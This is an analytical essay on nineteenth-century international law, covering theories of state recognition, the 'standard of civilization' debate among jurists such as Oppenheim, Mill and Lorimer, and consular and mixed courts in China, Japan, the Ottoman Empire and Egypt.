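Natural lawyers held that a people had rights because it lived under a government of its own, so nobody had to admit it first. In 1609 Grotius, writing in the interest of the Dutch East India Company, argued that the peoples of Java, Ceylon and the Moluccas had their own rulers and laws, so the Portuguese could not own those islands by discovering them. The Swiss diplomat Emer de Vattel took the idea further in *The Law of Nations* (1758), which statesmen used as a handbook for decades. He wrote that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic is as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom. Grotius had allowed kings to punish distant peoples for breaking natural law, but Vattel denied that they could.

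Natural law still left some peoples with little protection. Vattel called Spain's conquest of Mexico and Peru a usurpation, but he thought European settlers could rightfully take land from North American peoples who hunted on it and did not farm. Lawyers who based rights on nature had to decide what it required, and Vattel thought it required people to cultivate their land.

Positivists looked instead for rules that states had accepted by treaty or custom. These were easier to check, since a reader could look up the treaty. But this approach raised the question of which states had accepted them, and European lawyers mostly answered it by looking at the treaties and customs of Europe.

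The two approaches overlapped for decades. *Of the Foundation and History of the Law of Nations*, a lecture by the American judge James Kent from the 1820s, traces the law to "reason, morality, and custom", but as they had operated among "the civilized nations of Europe". Henry Wheaton also mixed the two, defining international law as the rules that reason deduces from the nature of a society of independent nations, as modified by general consent. The rules deduced by reason could have covered China, yet in 1836 he limited the law, with few exceptions, to Christian Europe and its descendants.

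By November 1845, when Wheaton wrote the preface to the third edition of his *Elements of International Law*, Britain had defeated China in a war and the United States had signed its own treaty with China. IR Folks from Times Past's *The Progress of International Law* (2013) reprints an extract in which Wheaton describes Christendom's rules as "more recently applied" to relations with "the Mohammedan and Pagan races". The sixth edition of *Elements*, published in 1855 after his death, kept his explanation that foreign powers had compelled China to give up its "anti-commercial and anti-social principles".

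### Why recognition made the difference

Oppenheim (1912), in *International Law*, the second edition of his textbook, put the constitutive theory in its sharpest form. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Sovereign states have no authority above them, so only their common consent can make law between them.
2. They give this consent expressly in treaties or tacitly through custom, and international law has no other source.
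3. The law therefore holds only among the states that share in this consent.
4. A new state joins when it agrees to follow the rules and the existing members agree to have it.
5. The members show their agreement through recognition, which they have no duty to give.

Oppenheim held that a state becomes a person in international law "through recognition only and exclusively". In his view, an unrecognized state could exist, with a people, a territory and a working government, but it had no standing in international law.

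He had some good evidence. Lawyers generally agreed that an unrecognized state could not claim a member's rights from other states, and he asked what purpose recognition served if a state had all its rights from birth. He also pointed out that Christian states in Europe had to win recognition. In 1878 the powers at the Congress of Berlin recognized Bulgaria, Montenegro, Serbia and Romania only on condition that they did not restrict their subjects' legal rights because of religion. He expected few refusals of recognition to last, because the state that refused would also lose trade and diplomatic contact.

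I̶n the fourth step, though, the conclusion outruns the premises.

The consent theory does not by itself give existing members a veto over newcomers. The existing states could all have agreed to a general rule that any community with a stable government became a member, and the law would still have rested on consent. Oppenheim denied that states had accepted such a rule, and he may have been right about their practice.

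He was also inconsistent about how much control a candidate had over its own admission. He wrote that China, Persia and Siam could see from Japan's example that full membership "depends entirely upon their own efforts". Yet he had just made entry conditional on the existing members' consent, which a candidate could not supply itself, and he later called recognition a matter of policy, not law.

### Members as judges

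Lawrence (1900), in *The Principles of International Law*, let the leading powers decide which states to admit. On wider European questions, he compared the Great Powers to the committee of a club. But he noted that a club's members adopt rules defining what the committee may do. The Great Powers had only the tacit consent of other states, so nobody could say exactly where their authority ended.

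Good conduct did not guarantee a favourable decision. Lawrence imagined a South Sea chief who gave the strongest evidence that he would follow civilized customs, and thought that European and American governments would probably still refuse to deal with him as they dealt with one another. Nomads would not qualify however civilized they became, because the law assumed that a state had a fixed territory. Even the people of Pitcairn Island, a few score descendants of the *Bounty* mutineers, were too few to qualify.

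The states that judged these cases often had something to gain. In November 1903, the United States recognized Panama three days after Panama broke away from Colombia, and within another two weeks signed a treaty that gave the United States control of a canal zone. In China, foreign governments benefited from delay. If Britain had declared Chinese courts good enough, it would have had to close its own court in Shanghai. British objections were not simply a pretext, since Chinese courts still used torture to obtain confessions, but China had no neutral judge to appeal to.

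### How could an outsider sign a treaty?

Britain held Hong Kong island under the 1842 Treaty of Nanking. It is hard to see how China could transfer an island under international law if it had no standing in that law, or why it lacked a state's other rights if it did. Oppenheim's theory made the problem worse, because he held that treaties bind only through a customary rule among the members that states must keep them, and an outsider had taken no part in that custom.

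Oppenheim argued that when a member signed a treaty with an outside state such as China, it tacitly recognized that state on the matters the treaty covered. He applied this even to treaties in which the outside state gave up territory. In his view, signing made that state a member "in some respects", so China could validly lease Port Arthur to Russia in 1898.

This answer has some merit, because two strangers can create obligations between themselves by making a contract, and a treaty could also count as recognition of a new European state. But if two parties are enough, the wider group's consent is unnecessary, and Morocco and Siam would have gained some standing through their early treaties, long before anyone examined their civilization. The answer also doesn't explain why China had enough legal personality to lease Port Arthur but not to try a Russian merchant in Shanghai.

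Oppenheim denied that treaties with peoples he did not consider states, including most of those in Africa, transferred anything. Like Westlake, he thought the signers usually did not understand them. In his view, the European state got its title by occupying the land and setting up an administration, and the agreement had only "a moral value". This avoids the contradiction but makes the treaties look pointless, although governments plainly wanted them. Craven's *The Invention of a Tradition* describes European consuls and explorers competing for exclusive treaties with African rulers, until *The Times* remarked in September 1884 that no map-maker could keep up with the new protectorates. Oppenheim explained that these agreements kept rivals away while a power prepared to occupy the land. This meant that a treaty could have legal effects for France or Germany without giving the chief who signed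 it any legal claim.

Some of the buyers were private. The English adventurer James Brooke acquired Sarawak, in Borneo, in 1841, and agents of King Leopold II of Belgium collected treaties from hundreds of chiefs along the Congo. Oppenheim placed such acquisitions outside international law. A buyer who wanted legal protection had to persuade the powers to recognize a new state, or persuade an existing member to adopt the acquisition. The English lawyer Travers Twiss, who supported Leopold's project, argued instead that chiefs could cede sovereignty to a private association.

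Anghie (2012), in *Finding the peripheries*, argues that European lawyers acknowledged the legal personality of non-European peoples mainly when those peoples were granting trading rights, land or sovereignty itself. When the same peoples tried to use sovereignty to keep Europeans out, the lawyers held that they had little or none. He also objects that positivists based law on consent but upheld treaties that rulers had signed under threat of force. That rule applied within Europe too, so France could not disown the loss of Alsace in 1871 on the grounds that it had lost the war. But France kept its courts and its place among the Great Powers, while a defeated Asian ruler might lose jurisdiction over foreigners throughout his country.

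Anghie's criticism fits what governments did better than it fits some jurists. Twiss consistently held that African treaties had legal force, while Oppenheim consistently denied it. Because the two disagreed, a government could use whichever argument helped it. Oppenheim was less careful about Korea, which he had considered only a doubtful member in 1905. After Korean ministers signed a treaty of annexation in 1910, while Japan controlled their country, he listed Korea among the states that had merged "voluntarily" into another.

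### Had the law ever been universal?

C. H. Alexandrowicz, a Polish-born lawyer who taught in Madras in the 1950s, studied the treaties that Europeans made with Asian rulers before 1800. He found that both sides negotiated as sovereigns under a law that neither regarded as purely European. In his account, positivist lawyers in the nineteenth century reduced this law to the law of a European club, and rulers who had already belonged to the family of nations became candidates for admission.

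The treaties are good evidence that Europeans once accepted Asian sovereignty, but weaker evidence that this acceptance protected anyone. In the early seventeenth century the Dutch got leaders in the Banda Islands, now part of Indonesia, to agree to sell their nutmeg only to them. When islanders kept selling to others, the Dutch East India Company called it a breach of treaty. In 1621 it conquered the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of their people. Under natural law the Bandanese could make a treaty, and the Dutch had a legal ground for punishing them when they broke it.

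Many later historians doubt that there was a clean break. Koskenniemi, in *Expanding Histories of International Law*, links much of the recent interest in the subject to postcolonial criticism, particularly Anghie's work. Anghie traces the problem to Vitoria's natural-law case for Spanish conquest. Jennifer Pitts describes the older law of nations as ambiguous, because Europeans presented it as universal although its history was heavily European. Some European critics of empire used this ambiguity to argue that the law limited what Europeans could do to other peoples, even where Europeans had no right to hold those peoples to it. Oppenheim's theory ruled out that argument because it gave members full discretion over outsiders. Alexandrowicz was therefore right that something had been lost, even if the earlier practice was harsher than he suggested.

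Craven gives the contest between natural law and positivism a smaller role. He builds on David Kennedy, a legal scholar who argued that twentieth-century lawyers exaggerated their predecessors' positivism to make their own ideas look more modern. For Craven, a more important change began in the late eighteenth century, when lawyers started writing histories of international law. These were histories of Europe, so they made the rest of the world look as if it had not yet joined in.

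Lorimer believed in natural law and still drew up his three zones, so positivism cannot have been necessary for exclusion. Other lawyers drew the boundary elsewhere. Oppenheim cites the Swiss jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli and the Italian Pasquale Fiore for the view that international law covered every state, civilized or not, and the Russian Friedrich Martens for the view that it covered only Christian ones. But a lawyer's view of the source of law did affect how much he had to explain. Lorimer had to say what was wrong with the Ottoman Empire, and a critic could dispute his reasons, whereas Oppenheim's theory did not require the members to give any.

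### Lauterpacht's duty to recognize

Hersch Lauterpacht held Oppenheim's former chair at Cambridge and edited later editions of his textbook, but he came to reject its view of recognition. In *Recognition of States in International Law* (1944), he argued that existing states have a legal duty to recognize any community that meets the conditions of statehood. Since no international body could make the decision, each government had to make it on behalf of international law and could not consider only its own interests. Recognition still created most of the new state's rights, as the constitutive theory held, but the new state was entitled to be recognized.

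He thought the declaratory theory, as most of its supporters stated it, was confused. They held that a state had rights as soon as it existed, but agreed with their opponents that no government had to recognize it. This meant a new state could claim the usual legal consequences of recognition but not recognition itself.

Lauterpacht compared the freedom to grant or refuse recognition with the old right to make war. Before governments renounced war in a 1928 treaty, a state had to respect its neighbour's independence in minute detail during peacetime, but could lawfully declare war and annex the whole country. Free choice over recognition left a similar gap in the law. He gave an example from 1919, when the United States did not recognize the government of Costa Rica. Costa Rica had declared war on Germany, but the American secretary of state reasoned that a government with no legal existence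 could not have declared war, and so could not sign the peace treaty.

Lauterpacht's most ingenious argument starts from the rule, accepted by nearly all lawyers, that a state must not recognize rebels while the parent state still has a real chance of defeating them. To apply this rule, one must be able to tell from the facts when a new state exists. Lauterpacht argued that if those facts are definite enough to make early recognition unlawful, they should also be definite enough to make recognition a duty once they are present.

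The argument leaves a gap, because a rule may forbid an act before a certain moment without requiring it afterwards. A person may not marry before a certain age, but has no duty to marry after reaching it. Lauterpacht partly filled the gap with evidence from diplomacy. In 1825 the British foreign secretary, George Canning, defended his recognition of Spain's former colonies in America. If Britain refused to recognize them, he wrote, it would have to hold Spain responsible for people Spain no longer controlled, or treat those people as answerable to nobody or as pirates. Non-recognition therefore harmed both outsiders and members. But Canning had written in 1822 that a power could give or withhold recognition "at its own good Pleasure", and Lauterpacht had to explain this away as a remark aimed at Spain.

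Lauterpacht also left the same governments in charge of judging. The United States delayed full recognition of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania until 1922, on the ground that a reunited Russia might still recover them. Lauterpacht took this as a careful effort to obey the law, but it could equally have been American policy towards Russia. The two are hard to tell apart when each government interprets the duty for itself. The duty also helps only those who meet the conditions, so someone like Lorimer could have applied it and still excluded nearly as many peoples as before. Lauterpacht ruled this out in a 1947 book, where he wrote that the law of recognition no longer distinguished between civilized and uncivilized states.

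### The Montevideo criteria

Governments in the Americas had already agreed on conditions for statehood that did not mention civilization. In December 1933, at a conference in Montevideo, the United States and most Latin American republics signed a Convention on the Rights and Duties of States. Article 1 lists four things a state should have: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Under Article 3, a state exists politically whether or not others recognize it. Article 9 bars foreigners from claiming more extensive rights than nationals, which would rule out consular courts.

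This is the treaty form of the declaratory theory, which *A conceptual history of recognition in British international legal thought* calls dominant today. The theory gives a new state a legal argument even against governments that dislike it. But each government still decides for itself whether the state meets the four conditions, and a state may struggle to show a capacity for foreign relations if no government will receive its envoys.

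Siam would have met the Montevideo criteria when it signed its treaty with Britain in 1855. Asante very probably would have met them too. This West African kingdom had a capital, a treasury and treaties with the British before they burned its capital in 1874. By the time the criteria were adopted in 1933, however, Britain had annexed Asante. Its people still lived on their land, but British officials handled their foreign relations, so the criteria gave them no claim to be a state.

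## Did the standard test reciprocity, or did it rank races?

Scholars still disagree about what European lawyers thought countries such as Asante lacked. On the functional reading, the rules between states worked only if both sides kept them, so Europeans could extend them only to governments able and willing to keep them too. On the racial reading, the lawyers had already put Europeans at the top of a racial hierarchy, and their tests gave it legal form. Reform could, in principle, qualify a government under the functional reading but not under the racial one.

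### Mill's case for reciprocity

The philosopher John Stuart Mill put the functional argument briefly in "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), now in Mill and Taylor's *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984). With the unstated steps filled in, it runs roughly like this:

1. No court or police force stands above states, so a government keeps the rules largely because it expects other governments to keep them too.
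2. A government that cannot control its people, or cannot look beyond an immediate gain, gives others no such assurance.
3. "Barbarian" governments are in this position.
4. Civilized states therefore owe barbarians the ordinary morality "between man and man", but no respect for their independence.

The first two steps are sensible. Mill supported the third mostly by assertion, writing that "barbarians will not reciprocate" because "their minds are not capable of so great an effort". Merchants did fear foreign courts. In 1784 a British ship near Canton fired a salute that killed two Chinese, apparently by accident, and the Chinese authorities strangled the gunner. But China was enforcing its law effectively. The British objected to the law itself, which is different from saying that a government cannot keep rules.

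Mill's second reason was that barbarians would probably benefit from foreign rule, as he believed Gaul and Spain had benefited from Rome. This reason doesn't depend on reciprocity, so under it a people could keep every promise it made and still have no right to independence. Beaumont and Li, who read Mill more mildly, argue that he accepted paternal rule over a less civilized people but rejected aggression to establish it, and that he found conquest easier to justify when barbarians had attacked first. Their reading makes him less of an imperialist, but it still leaves a "barbarous" people without the protection he gave to Hungary or Italy.

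Mill's main example was Oudh, a kingdom in northern India. In an 1801 treaty, its ruler promised to reform his administration and follow British advice. Mill wrote that successive rulers ignored this promise for fifty years, and that Britain was right to annex the country in 1856. He knew the case well, because he had worked for the East India Company until 1858 and had handled its correspondence with the Indian princes for much of that time.

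The rulers of Oudh had kept other promises, though. They had given up about half their territory to pay for the Company's troops, and they lent the Company large sums for its wars against Nepal and Burma. Mill also admitted that British protection had helped to ruin their government, because a prince with British soldiers behind him no longer had to fear his subjects. In 1837 the Company signed a new treaty with Oudh. Its directors in London then annulled the treaty, but the governor-general let the king believe that most of it still stood. Oudh may well have been badly governed, but its history is poor evidence that only the British could keep an agreement.

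Mill handled European rule-breaking differently. In 1849 Russia sent troops to crush a Hungarian revolt against Austria. Mill considered Russia's action a grave violation of the rule against intervention, and he thought Britain and France should have threatened to intervene on Hungary's side. He did not suggest that Russia had lost its right to independence.

### Lorimer's reciprocating will

Lorimer made reciprocity a formal criterion for recognition. A state needed both the will and the power to return the recognition it asked for. He thought that others should presume this "reciprocating will" unless they had evidence against it, because every people knew some version of the golden rule. A state that met these conditions had a right to recognition, and existing states could not treat it as a favour.

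This is more generous than Mill, except on religion. Lorimer pointed out that Britain gave citizenship to Muslims, Jews and atheists without examining their beliefs, because the law would restrain anyone who acted on a hostile creed. Nothing restrained a state in the same way, he argued, so if a state professed a creed that denied rights to outsiders, other states had to "take it at its word". The argument has some merit, because a government that sincerely believed it had a duty to conquer its neighbours would be a dangerous treaty partner.

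Lorimer then sorted the world's religions. Christianity passed, and so in principle did what he called the "Aryan" religions of Asia, because he thought they let people discover right and wrong through their own nature. The ethics of ancient China also passed, and he quoted an Edinburgh colleague who believed that the philosopher Mencius had anticipated the best English moral theory by some two thousand years. Judaism and Islam failed because, in his view, they rested only on direct revelation to a chosen group, so their followers could not accept that anyone outside that group had a valid law.

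Lorimer thought no political reform could change this result for a Muslim state. The Ottoman government had promised equality to its non-Muslim subjects in 1856 and issued a constitution in 1876. Lorimer thought both were dishonest, and that even honest, fully working constitutions would not have improved Turkey's international character, because the Koran would still contradict them. He wrote that to speak of recognizing Muslim states "as a question of time, is to talk nonsense". He allowed that Muslims might one day accept Christian ethics or follow a new prophet, but he expected this to take a very long time.

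Ottoman conduct had little bearing on Lorimer's judgment of the empire. The empire had made treaties with Christian powers since the sixteenth century and had fought beside Britain and France in the Crimean War. Lorimer took such treaties for granted in his category of partial recognition. He conceded that nations often behave better than their creeds, but insisted that they always return to those creeds in the end.

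Lorimer judged Catholic states more leniently than the Ottoman Empire. He believed that the Jesuits had often robbed Catholicism of its ethical character, and he cited Ireland's ties to Rome as a strong reason to deny it a separate international position. Yet he accepted the Catholic states of Europe "without hesitation" because he thought dogma was losing its hold there. So he judged France by how the French lived, but the Ottoman Empire by its scripture. Ties to Rome should have counted against Belgium as much as against Ireland, but Belgium was already independent and Ireland was under British rule.

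One European state did fail Lorimer's test. In his account, revolutionary France lost its recognition in 1793, after its government ordered its generals to spread the revolution by force, and regained it when the monarchy returned. France could therefore recover by changing its constitution, which he said would do nothing for Turkey. He also found that no secular monarchy of his day openly sought universal dominion, so the British, German and Russian empires all passed, even though Britain had occupied Egypt the year before his book came out.

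Lorimer's pages on Jews make it hard to believe that creed was the real test. Benjamin Disraeli, twice prime minister, had been an Anglican since the age of twelve, yet Lorimer traced his foreign policy to a "Semitic" outlook and wrote that conversion to Christianity generally left Jews unchanged. An objection to what Judaism taught should not have applied to a man who had left it in childhood, so Lorimer was by then judging by descent.

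Lorimer may not have been typical. Schütze (2025), in *'Victorian' Traditions*, calls him the "most idiosyncratic illustration" of a wider return to Christian ideas in British international law, and *James Lorimer and the character of sovereigns* doubts that he had much influence. Few diplomats who dealt with Constantinople can have followed his theology. But his book shows that a clever lawyer could start from reciprocity, reason at length, and end with a ranking that no conduct could alter. He even described the weakness that allowed this: each state set the requirements and judged who met them, and could "twist both facts and law" to suit its prejudices.

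### The racial reading

For Anghie, in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, a case like Lorimer's is no aberration, because colonialism was central to how the law developed. His argument can also be put in steps:

1. European lawyers assumed that their own societies were civilized and that other peoples differed from them in some basic way.
2. They worked out what sovereignty meant by reference to this difference, so European institutions became the measure of a state.
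3. The difference then justified conquest, guardianship or supervised reform, which would supposedly remove it.
4. European authority over other peoples depended on the difference, so Europeans had a reason to go on finding it.

Gevers (2021), in *Unwhitening the World*, adds that when lawyers remade their subject in the late nineteenth century, "international" came to mean an imagined white world that they themselves lived in.

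A pattern of rejecting non-Europeans who had met the requirements and accepting Europeans who had not would support the argument that the standard ranked races. Racist remarks in textbooks do not prove it, just as a customs officer's contempt for foreigners does not prove that he charges them the wrong duty.

Tzouvala thinks both readings describe something real. In her account, lawyers alternated between two arguments. Using what she calls the "logic of improvement", they promised a country equal rights if it carried out capitalist reforms, such as secure property, enforceable contracts and openness to foreign investment. Using the "logic of biology", they claimed that some peoples could never qualify because they were different by nature. She attributes the combination to capitalism, which spread its legal institutions across the world while keeping some regions subordinate to others.

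This explains how Lorimer, in a single passage, could treat Japan's rank as something it could improve and the Turks' rank as natural. It is also hard to refute, because it can attribute a country's admission to the logic of improvement and its exclusion to the logic of biology. In Völkerrechtsblog's interview *Relapse into 'Civilisation'?!*, Tzouvala says this mixture of stability and flexibility has kept the idea of civilization alive. She may be right, but a theory that fits every outcome needs some other support. Her more specific claim, about capitalist reform, can at least be checked.

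### Did meeting the tests bring admission?

The standard did eventually test reciprocity for Japan, which is the best case for the functional reading. Japan rewrote its laws, and the consular courts closed. A strict racial bar would have kept them open. Racial hierarchy plainly survived Japan's admission, though, since in 1919 Japan failed to get a clause on racial equality into the League's Covenant. Hawaii had a written constitution by 1840, and in 1843 Britain and France jointly declared that they considered it an independent state. In 1893 American residents overthrew its queen while United States marines stood by, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

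Haiti comes close to a controlled experiment, because it is very difficult to find a failure of reciprocity that explains why it was refused recognition. After it won independence from France in 1804, its elite spoke French, its people were largely Catholic, and from the 1820s it had a civil code modelled on the French one. American merchants traded there throughout. France withheld recognition until 1825, when it sent warships and demanded 150 million francs in compensation. The United States waited until 1862, after the senators from the slave states had left Congress. Southern politicians had said openly that they would not receive black diplomats in Washington. They also feared that recognizing a state founded by a slave revolt would encourage another, so their motives mixed interest with prejudice.

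The Cherokee in Georgia had a similar experience. By 1828 they had farms, courts, a written constitution and a newspaper in their own script. Some of them owned slaves, as their white neighbours did. Because they farmed, Vattel's argument against peoples who lived by hunting could not apply to them. Georgia declared their laws void. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1832, but six years later American troops drove some 16,000 of them west, and perhaps a quarter died. They had reformed thoroughly, and on capitalist lines, but Georgians wanted their land.

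### What happened when members failed

The powers did sometimes test Europeans. At Berlin they made religious equality a condition of recognizing Romania, but Romania barely honoured it. It naturalized fewer than a thousand Jews as a group, all of them army veterans, and left most of the rest to apply individually. Britain, France and Germany recognized Romania anyway in 1880. Lorimer cited this as an example of the great powers taking a newcomer "by the hand".

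Russia, long a full member, kept most of its peasants in serfdom or similar bondage until 1861. Lorimer used its autocracy and communal landholding as his main example of political ideals that might always differ from western Europe's. Russia also counts against Tzouvala's claim about capitalist reform, because nobody asked it to break up the village commune before treating it as an equal.

In 1891 a mob in New Orleans lynched eleven men of Italian origin, several of them Italian citizens. When Italy protested, the federal government said it had no power to prosecute, and no court convicted anyone. Consular courts were supposed to exist solely to protect foreigners, yet Italy did not ask for one in Louisiana. It withdrew its minister, and the United States paid compensation.

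Slavery is harder to reconcile with the functional reading. Brazil agreed in 1826 to stop importing slaves and then imported several hundred thousand more. Britain responded in 1845 by authorizing its navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, but Brazil remained a recognized state throughout, and slavery itself lasted there until 1888. Like Mill on Russia, the British treated the breach only as a broken promise, though they were apt to take a breach by a ruler they thought "barbarous" as proof that he could not make promises at all.

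A defender of the functional reading can explain why Germany kept its standing after its troops killed tens of thousands of Herero in South West Africa from 1904. Reciprocity concerns what members owe one another, and Germany had broken no promise to France or Britain. (The victors of the First World War did use its colonial record as a reason to take its colonies, but by then they had defeated it.) But if cruelty to people under a state's own rule had no bearing on reciprocity, then the Ottoman Empire's treatment of its Christians had none either. European lawyers thought it did, and gave it as a reason for intervening.

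### Who kept their agreements?

Mill's third premise is a factual claim, and American relations with China give reason to doubt it. In September 1885 white miners at Rock Springs, Wyoming, killed at least 28 Chinese workers. No court convicted anyone. China's minister in Washington pointed out that his government had compensated Americans for injuries in China, and asked for the same in return. The American government denied that it had any legal duty to pay, but Congress later voted about $148,000 as an act of generosity.

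Three years later the United States broke its treaties outright. Chae Chan Ping, a labourer who had lived in San Francisco for twelve years, visited China with an official certificate that entitled him to return. While he was sailing back, Congress cancelled all such certificates. In 1889 the Supreme Court acknowledged that the new law contradicted treaties of 1868 and 1880, but upheld it. The United States kept its consular courts in China for another half-century.

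China's own record was mixed. Mobs there attacked missionaries, and the court resisted letting foreign envoys live in Beijing even after agreeing to it. The older East Asian order was also openly unequal. *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law* (Shahabuddin, 2019) describes a system in which the Chinese emperor set the terms and other rulers paid tribute. When Japan asked for equal status in the sixteenth century, China refused. A European who complained that China would not treat his country as an equal had a point. But the system had elaborate rules that its members often followed for generations, which Mill said barbarians could not do. And once China had lost its wars and signed European treaties, the inequality favored the Europeans.

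### Race, religion or power

In these cases, members broke promises and failed to protect foreigners without losing their rank, while some outsiders did what Europeans asked and got nothing for it, so the standard was not a neutral test of reciprocity. Nor was it a simple colour bar, because Japan and Hawaii got in. Ireland fits neither reading well. Its people were European and Christian, but Lorimer still found grounds to exclude them. He did wonder, though, whether a difference of race explained Britain's "Celtic problem".

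Japan's treatment of its neighbours is also awkward for the racial reading. In 1876 Japan forced a treaty on Korea that put Japanese residents there under the jurisdiction of Japanese consuls. Shahabuddin argues that Japanese scholars adopted the European standard for practical purposes and soon used its language for their own empire. They could do so easily because Japan had ranked its neighbours long before Europeans arrived and had claimed superiority over Korea for centuries. Anghie could answer that Japan was copying a European device, and in the case of the treaty it plainly was. But the method worked equally well for Japan, so it cannot have depended entirely on a belief in white superiority.

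It is harder to tell whether reform or military strength did more for the countries that succeeded. Japan built up its courts and its navy in the same decades, so we cannot separate their effects there. Ethiopia is a better test because it beat an Italian army in 1896 without having modernized its courts. Italy recognized its independence within months, but in 1908 Ethiopia signed a treaty that gave France's consul jurisdiction over French citizens in the country. The victory had saved Ethiopia from becoming a colony, but France still did not trust Ethiopian judges.

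## How did foreign courts work in countries that only partly qualified?

The French consul in Ethiopia tried his countrymen after 1908, as French consuls in Constantinople had done since the sixteenth century. The consuls in Constantinople had this power under the capitulations (from the Latin word for "chapters"), which were grants of privilege from the sultan. The Ottoman Empire already let its Greek, Armenian and Jewish subjects settle many disputes in their own courts, and under the capitulations it treated foreign merchants in much the same way. *Beneath Sovereignty* (Todd, 2018) describes the early grants as useful to both sides. The sultan made them freely, and the merchants were few, lived in separate quarters and could not buy property.

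In 1838 Britain obtained a treaty with the Ottoman Empire that confirmed British subjects' privileges "now and for ever". The treaty turned a favour into an obligation under international law, just before the number of Europeans in Ottoman ports began to rise.

Western governments carried the arrangement to East Asia in the same years. The Treaty of Nanking of 1842 did not mention consular courts, but Britain added them in trade regulations the following year. The American treaty of 1844 stated explicitly that Chinese officials would punish Chinese offenders under Chinese law and that American consuls would try Americans under American law. Ruskola, in *Legal Orientalism*, connects that treaty with an American belief that China had no real law. Siam accepted British consular jurisdiction in 1855, and Japan accepted the American and British versions in 1858.

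Chinese officials gave up the power to try foreigners more easily than a French minister would have. Cassel's explanation in *Grounds of Judgment* is that the treaty system developed through interaction with local precedents and institutions. Manchus living in Chinese cities had long answered to their own officers, and special officials helped to judge disputes between Manchus and Chinese. Letting the British discipline their own people probably looked like a similar arrangement. In 1871 China and Japan even granted each other the same privilege, and Chinese consuls tried Chinese residents of Yokohama and Nagasaki until the two countries went to war in 1894.

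### One dispute, two courts

If a British trader in Shanghai refused to pay a Chinese merchant for a delivery of silk in 1880, the merchant had to sue in a British court, because plaintiffs had to use the court of the defendant's nationality. In Shanghai this was the British Supreme Court, opened in 1865, where a professional judge applied English law. A Chinese official could attend and protest but had no vote. If the merchant lost, he could appeal to the Privy Council in London, about six weeks away by steamer. In a smaller port, his case would have started before the consul, an administrator who often had no legal training, and the first appeal would have gone to Shanghai.

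The trader replies that the silk was rotten and that the merchant owes him damages. The British court cannot award them, because it has no authority over a Chinese subject. The trader must bring a second case in Shanghai's Mixed Court, where a Chinese magistrate sits with a British assessor and applies Chinese law and local commercial custom. An appeal goes to the daotai, the senior Chinese official in the area, who decides it with the British consul. The two courts can reach opposite conclusions about the same silk, and neither can overrule the other.

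If the buyer had been of another nationality, the case would have gone to a different court, under different law, with a different place of appeal. Suing three partners from three countries could require three lawsuits. If a French witness lied in the British court, only a French court could punish him.

The arrangement was less even than it looked, because a British assessor took an active part in the trader's case, while the Chinese official in the merchant's case could only watch.

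Criminal cases caused the most resentment. Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* describes how the British freighter *Normanton* sank off Japan in October 1886. The British officers and crew got away in the two lifeboats, and every Japanese passenger drowned. A British court at Hyogo cleared the crew. After an outcry in Japan, a second British court convicted the captain of manslaughter but sentenced him to only three months in prison. In 1907 the American court in Shanghai tried Henry Demenil, who had killed a Tibetan lama in Yunnan. The judge acquitted him, partly because "the rarefied mountain air of the locality" had affected Demenil's nerves.

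Small countries could use the system too. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan killed twenty-six people. A Belgian, Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium objected that only a Belgian consul could try him, and the Ottoman government eventually released him. Belgium could not have intimidated the sultan alone, but, as Kayaoglu points out, it was one of fifteen Western states with such rights in the empire, and the great powers usually defended the system together.

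### The Mixed Court at Shanghai

The consuls had no treaty power over Chinese people. This became a problem in the 1850s and 1860s, when civil war drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into Shanghai's foreign-run settlement. According to Lee's *Law and Local Autonomy at the International Mixed Court of Shanghai* (1990), China's new foreign office and British diplomats founded the Mixed Court together, and Chinese and foreigners ran it jointly from 1864 to 1927.

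Under rules agreed in 1869, the Chinese magistrate heard cases alone when they involved only Chinese people and with a foreign assessor when they involved a foreigner. Serious crimes went to the ordinary Chinese courts. The assessors gradually took a larger part, especially in prosecutions that the settlement's police brought against Chinese residents. *On the Conflicts between the Chinese and Foreign Judges in the Trials* (Hong, 2006) finds that the two sides appeared harmonious but never really agreed on how to conduct trials. In December 1905, a magistrate and a British assessor quarrelled in open court over which jail should hold a Chinese widow accused of kidnapping. A strike and a riot followed, and the police shot several Chinese protesters dead.

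During the revolution of 1911 the court's magistrates fled or lost their authority, and the foreign consuls took over the court. They appointed and paid the Chinese judges, and the settlement's police ran its jail. Foreign assessors now sat even in civil suits between two Chinese residents. No treaty allowed the takeover. The consuls presented it as an emergency measure, but it lasted fifteen years.

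The court's political trials made it notorious. In May 1925 it was due to try several Chinese students, and a crowd gathered to protest their arrest and the recent killing of a Chinese worker at a Japanese-owned mill. Police under British command fired on the protesters and killed at least nine. The strikes and boycotts that followed, known as the May Thirtieth Movement, made foreign control of the court much harder to defend.

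In August 1926, the consuls of fifteen countries signed an agreement to return the Shanghai Mixed Court to Chinese control. Its text, in the U.S. State Department's *Provisional Agreement for the Rendition of the Shanghai Mixed Court* (1926), let the provincial government of Jiangsu appoint the judges but preserved some foreign influence. When a foreigner with treaty rights brought a case, a consular official could still sit with the judge. In criminal cases that affected the settlement's "peace and order", the senior consul could send a deputy. The deputy could record an objection but could not block a judgment, and he needed the judge's permission to question a witness. The settlement's police kept charge of most of the prisons, and the senior consul chose the candidate for chief clerk, who managed the court's money. The new court opened in January 1927.

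### The Mixed Courts of Egypt

Consuls in Egypt, a largely self-governing Ottoman province, had pushed their powers further than consuls elsewhere in the empire. In other provinces, an Ottoman court heard disputes between locals and foreigners, with a consular interpreter present. From the 1850s, a creditor in Egypt could sue a foreigner only before that foreigner's own consul. Egypt had seventeen consular courts, whose appeals went to places such as Aix-en-Provence, Ancona and Trieste. The number of people under foreign jurisdiction rose from about 6,000 in 1840 to 100,000 in the 1880s.

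Some residents used their consuls to extract money from the Egyptian government. In 1866 a debt-ridden Frenchman named Carbonel demanded 1.5 million francs, alleging that the governor of Alexandria had promised to buy unlimited hay from him for five years. French consuls pressed his claim until the ministry's own lawyers in Paris rejected it. Other claimants were paid. Todd found a list in which a French consul general reported settling twenty-nine claims against Egypt over eight months in 1868, twenty of which had brought in a total of 900,000 francs.

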